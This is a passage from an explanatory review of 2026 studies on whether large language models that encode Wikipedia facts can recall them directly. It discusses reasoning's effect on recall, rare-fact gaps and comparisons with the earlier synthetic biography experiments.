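The encoding tests never allow reasoning, because a model might then work out the answer instead of remembering it. Each fact also has four multiple-choice questions, which test whether the model can recognize the answer.

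### What the models could recall

The 13 models came from Google's Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Gemma 3 families and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families. They gave about 4.5 million answers in total. The table shows seven of the models. Its last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of encoded facts that each model could recall directly.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Direct recall / encoded |
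|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |

Most of the errors that the strongest models still make are on facts they have encoded. After reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro still failed on about 12.5% of the facts, and it had encoded seven eighths of those.

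The high encoding rates apply to this benchmark, not to facts in general. The researchers deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, from a source that developers tend to favor in training. A model might well not have encoded a fact from a local newspaper.

Calderon and Yona (2026) write in a summary of their study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, that scaling improves what a model stores more than what it can access. The Gemma results only weakly support this. From the 4-billion to the 27-billion-parameter model, the share of facts encoded rose from 43% to 76%, but the share of encoded facts recalled directly also rose, from 24% to 47%. The number of recall failures stayed high partly because only encoded facts can count as recall failures, and the larger models had encoded more of them.

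The standard for knowing a fact is also stricter, since a model must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it but pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded it. An unsigned blog post, *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), points out that this makes some gap inevitable. It argues that the pattern of failures, especially the greater difficulty with rare facts, is better evidence than the size of the gap.

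### Where recall fails

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The results for GPT-5 were:

| | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 90.7% | 98.4% | About 8 points |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 52.9% | 77.8% | About 25 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with or without reasoning | 79.3% | 93.8% | About 15 points |

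The researchers conclude that models store most rare facts but struggle to retrieve them. This fairly describes the errors on this benchmark, where about 43% of the facts from the least viewed pages were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 9% that were not encoded.

GPT-5 failed to encode 1.6% of the popular facts and 9.3% of the rare ones, nearly a sixfold increase, while its recall failure rate only about doubled, from 22.2% to 47.1%. So these results don't establish that rarity affects recall more than encoding. The encoding gap looks small in percentage points because almost every popular fact passes such a lenient test. The pattern the blog post considers the stronger evidence therefore also depends partly on how the researchers measured encoding.

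The researchers compared success rates for the two wordings of the questions in 104 statistical tests, covering every model with and without reasoning, and found no significant differences. This seems to conflict with their broader claim that recall depends on how closely a question matches the training text, including its phrasing. But the tests compared overall success rates, so they could miss facts that a model recalls in only one wording if there were about as many such facts for each wording. Both wordings also leave out the article, which is a much larger change than rewording a question.

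Almost every model did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. The researchers therefore attribute the difficulty to recall rather than to a missing link between the two names.

### How reasoning helps

With reasoning, the Gemini and GPT-5 models, which were trained to reason before answering, recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

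Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make the eight answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts, or help it retrieve a fact it has stored.

Reasoning also increased the number of questions that the Gemini and GPT-5 models answered correctly nearly every time, so more varied answers can't fully explain their gains. When prompted to think step by step, the larger Gemma models, which had no special training in reasoning, were more likely to get at least one answer right but became less consistent.

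Inference is harder to rule out. The difference between encoded and unencoded facts suggests that models retrieve the answers, but a model that has encoded a fact has probably also encoded related facts from which it could infer the answer. The comparison group is also very small for the best models. Gemini-3-Pro had failed to encode only about 40 facts, which were probably among the hardest in the benchmark. The researchers' best argument against inference is that each question is about a single fact and needs no chain of deductions.

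Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the effect of reasoning more directly, though the two studies share two authors and so are not fully independent. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of template-based questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation helped even without meaningful content. But the benefit faded when the filler became too long, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

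The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts mentioned in the model's reasoning and gave them back to it as a short list, with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement, as measured by whether any of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. They removed statements that directly answered the question, but the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list, so the model may sometimes have recognized it rather than recalled it.

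Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. When its reasoning contained invented facts, its final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

Related facts may help a model recall an answer in the same way that the earlier sentences of a biography do. The model trained on bioS single could predict a person's employer after text that gave their other attributes, but not from the name alone. A model that first generates the facts it can recall about a subject restores some of that missing context. Neither study tested this directly, for example by checking whether the facts that helped most had preceded the answer in the original article.

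Models do not automatically reason in the way that most helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models recalled less by default than they could, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can improve recall.

### Later models and other tests

Calderon and Yona's August 2026 summary added no newer models, but other groups have tested some with different methods.

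*ShadowBench* (2026) compares ordinary questions with questions that hide the subject's name. For lesser-known subjects in entertainment, hiding the name lowered accuracy by about 21% for GPT-5.4 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits the finding from the biography experiments that models attach facts mainly to names. But without the name, a model must first identify the subject, so some of the errors may come from that step.

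Large models appear to do much better in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026). The three strongest systems failed to give any verified answer to only 2.2% to 2.7% of 1,094 questions about obscure facts. Many of these questions have several documented answers, and a model avoided complete failure by giving just one. Models more often left out some of the answers. Calderon and colleagues required a model to answer four questions about each fact, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable.

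A more direct way to detect stored facts is to give the model only the first token of the answer, so that it has to supply the rest without help from the surrounding article. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses this method and compares the effect with that of equally plausible wrong first tokens.

### Comparison with the biography experiments

Calderon and colleagues use "encoded" to mean nearly the same as "memorized" in the biography experiments. In both cases, the model can give the fact when given the text that precedes it. Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly what their models were trained on, but Calderon and colleagues have to assume that the models they tested were trained on the Wikipedia article.

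A model might also guess the answer from other details in the article, just as the words "insurance agent" could help a model predict Allstate in bioR. The smallest Gemma model had encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely guess the answer this way, but a stronger one could make better use of the same clues. Researchers could estimate how often models guess correctly by testing them on facts that became public after their training data ended.

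"Recalled" is a stricter standard than "extractable" because it includes reversed questions, which the 2023 question test did not. Counting only the direct questions cuts the failures roughly in half:

| Model | Encoded facts recalled, all four questions | Direct questions only | Direct questions only, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 74% | 86.9% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 83.0% | 95.0% |

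On the closest equivalent of the biography test, these models therefore failed on 13% to 17% of encoded facts when answering without reasoning. That rate is far below the 90% for bioS single but higher than the 3.4% for bioS multi5+permute.

The comparison is still loose because the web text used to train commercial models may contain questions about the same Wikipedia facts, which would make the models look better at extracting facts than they are.

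The results support part of the biography findings in large models trained on ordinary text. These models can often complete a passage that states a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. The results cannot show whether a lack of varied wording causes the failures, because the training data are unknown and no experiment changed them. Facts from rarely viewed pages probably appear both in fewer wordings and less often. The planted-fact experiments could separate these two possible causes, but only in much smaller models.

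Fine-tuning after pretraining may also cause recall failures. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on questions from one specialist field reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison alone does not prove that the model still stored the answers it could no longer give. But commercial models are extensively fine-tuned, and some of their recall failures could come from that rather than from the wording of the pretraining text.

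Researchers could test these explanations on open models such as OLMo, whose training data is public. They could run WikiProfile on a copy saved before fine-tuning and on the finished model, then search the training data for each fact. The biography explanation would have much stronger support if, among facts that appeared equally often, those stated in more wordings were easier to recall.
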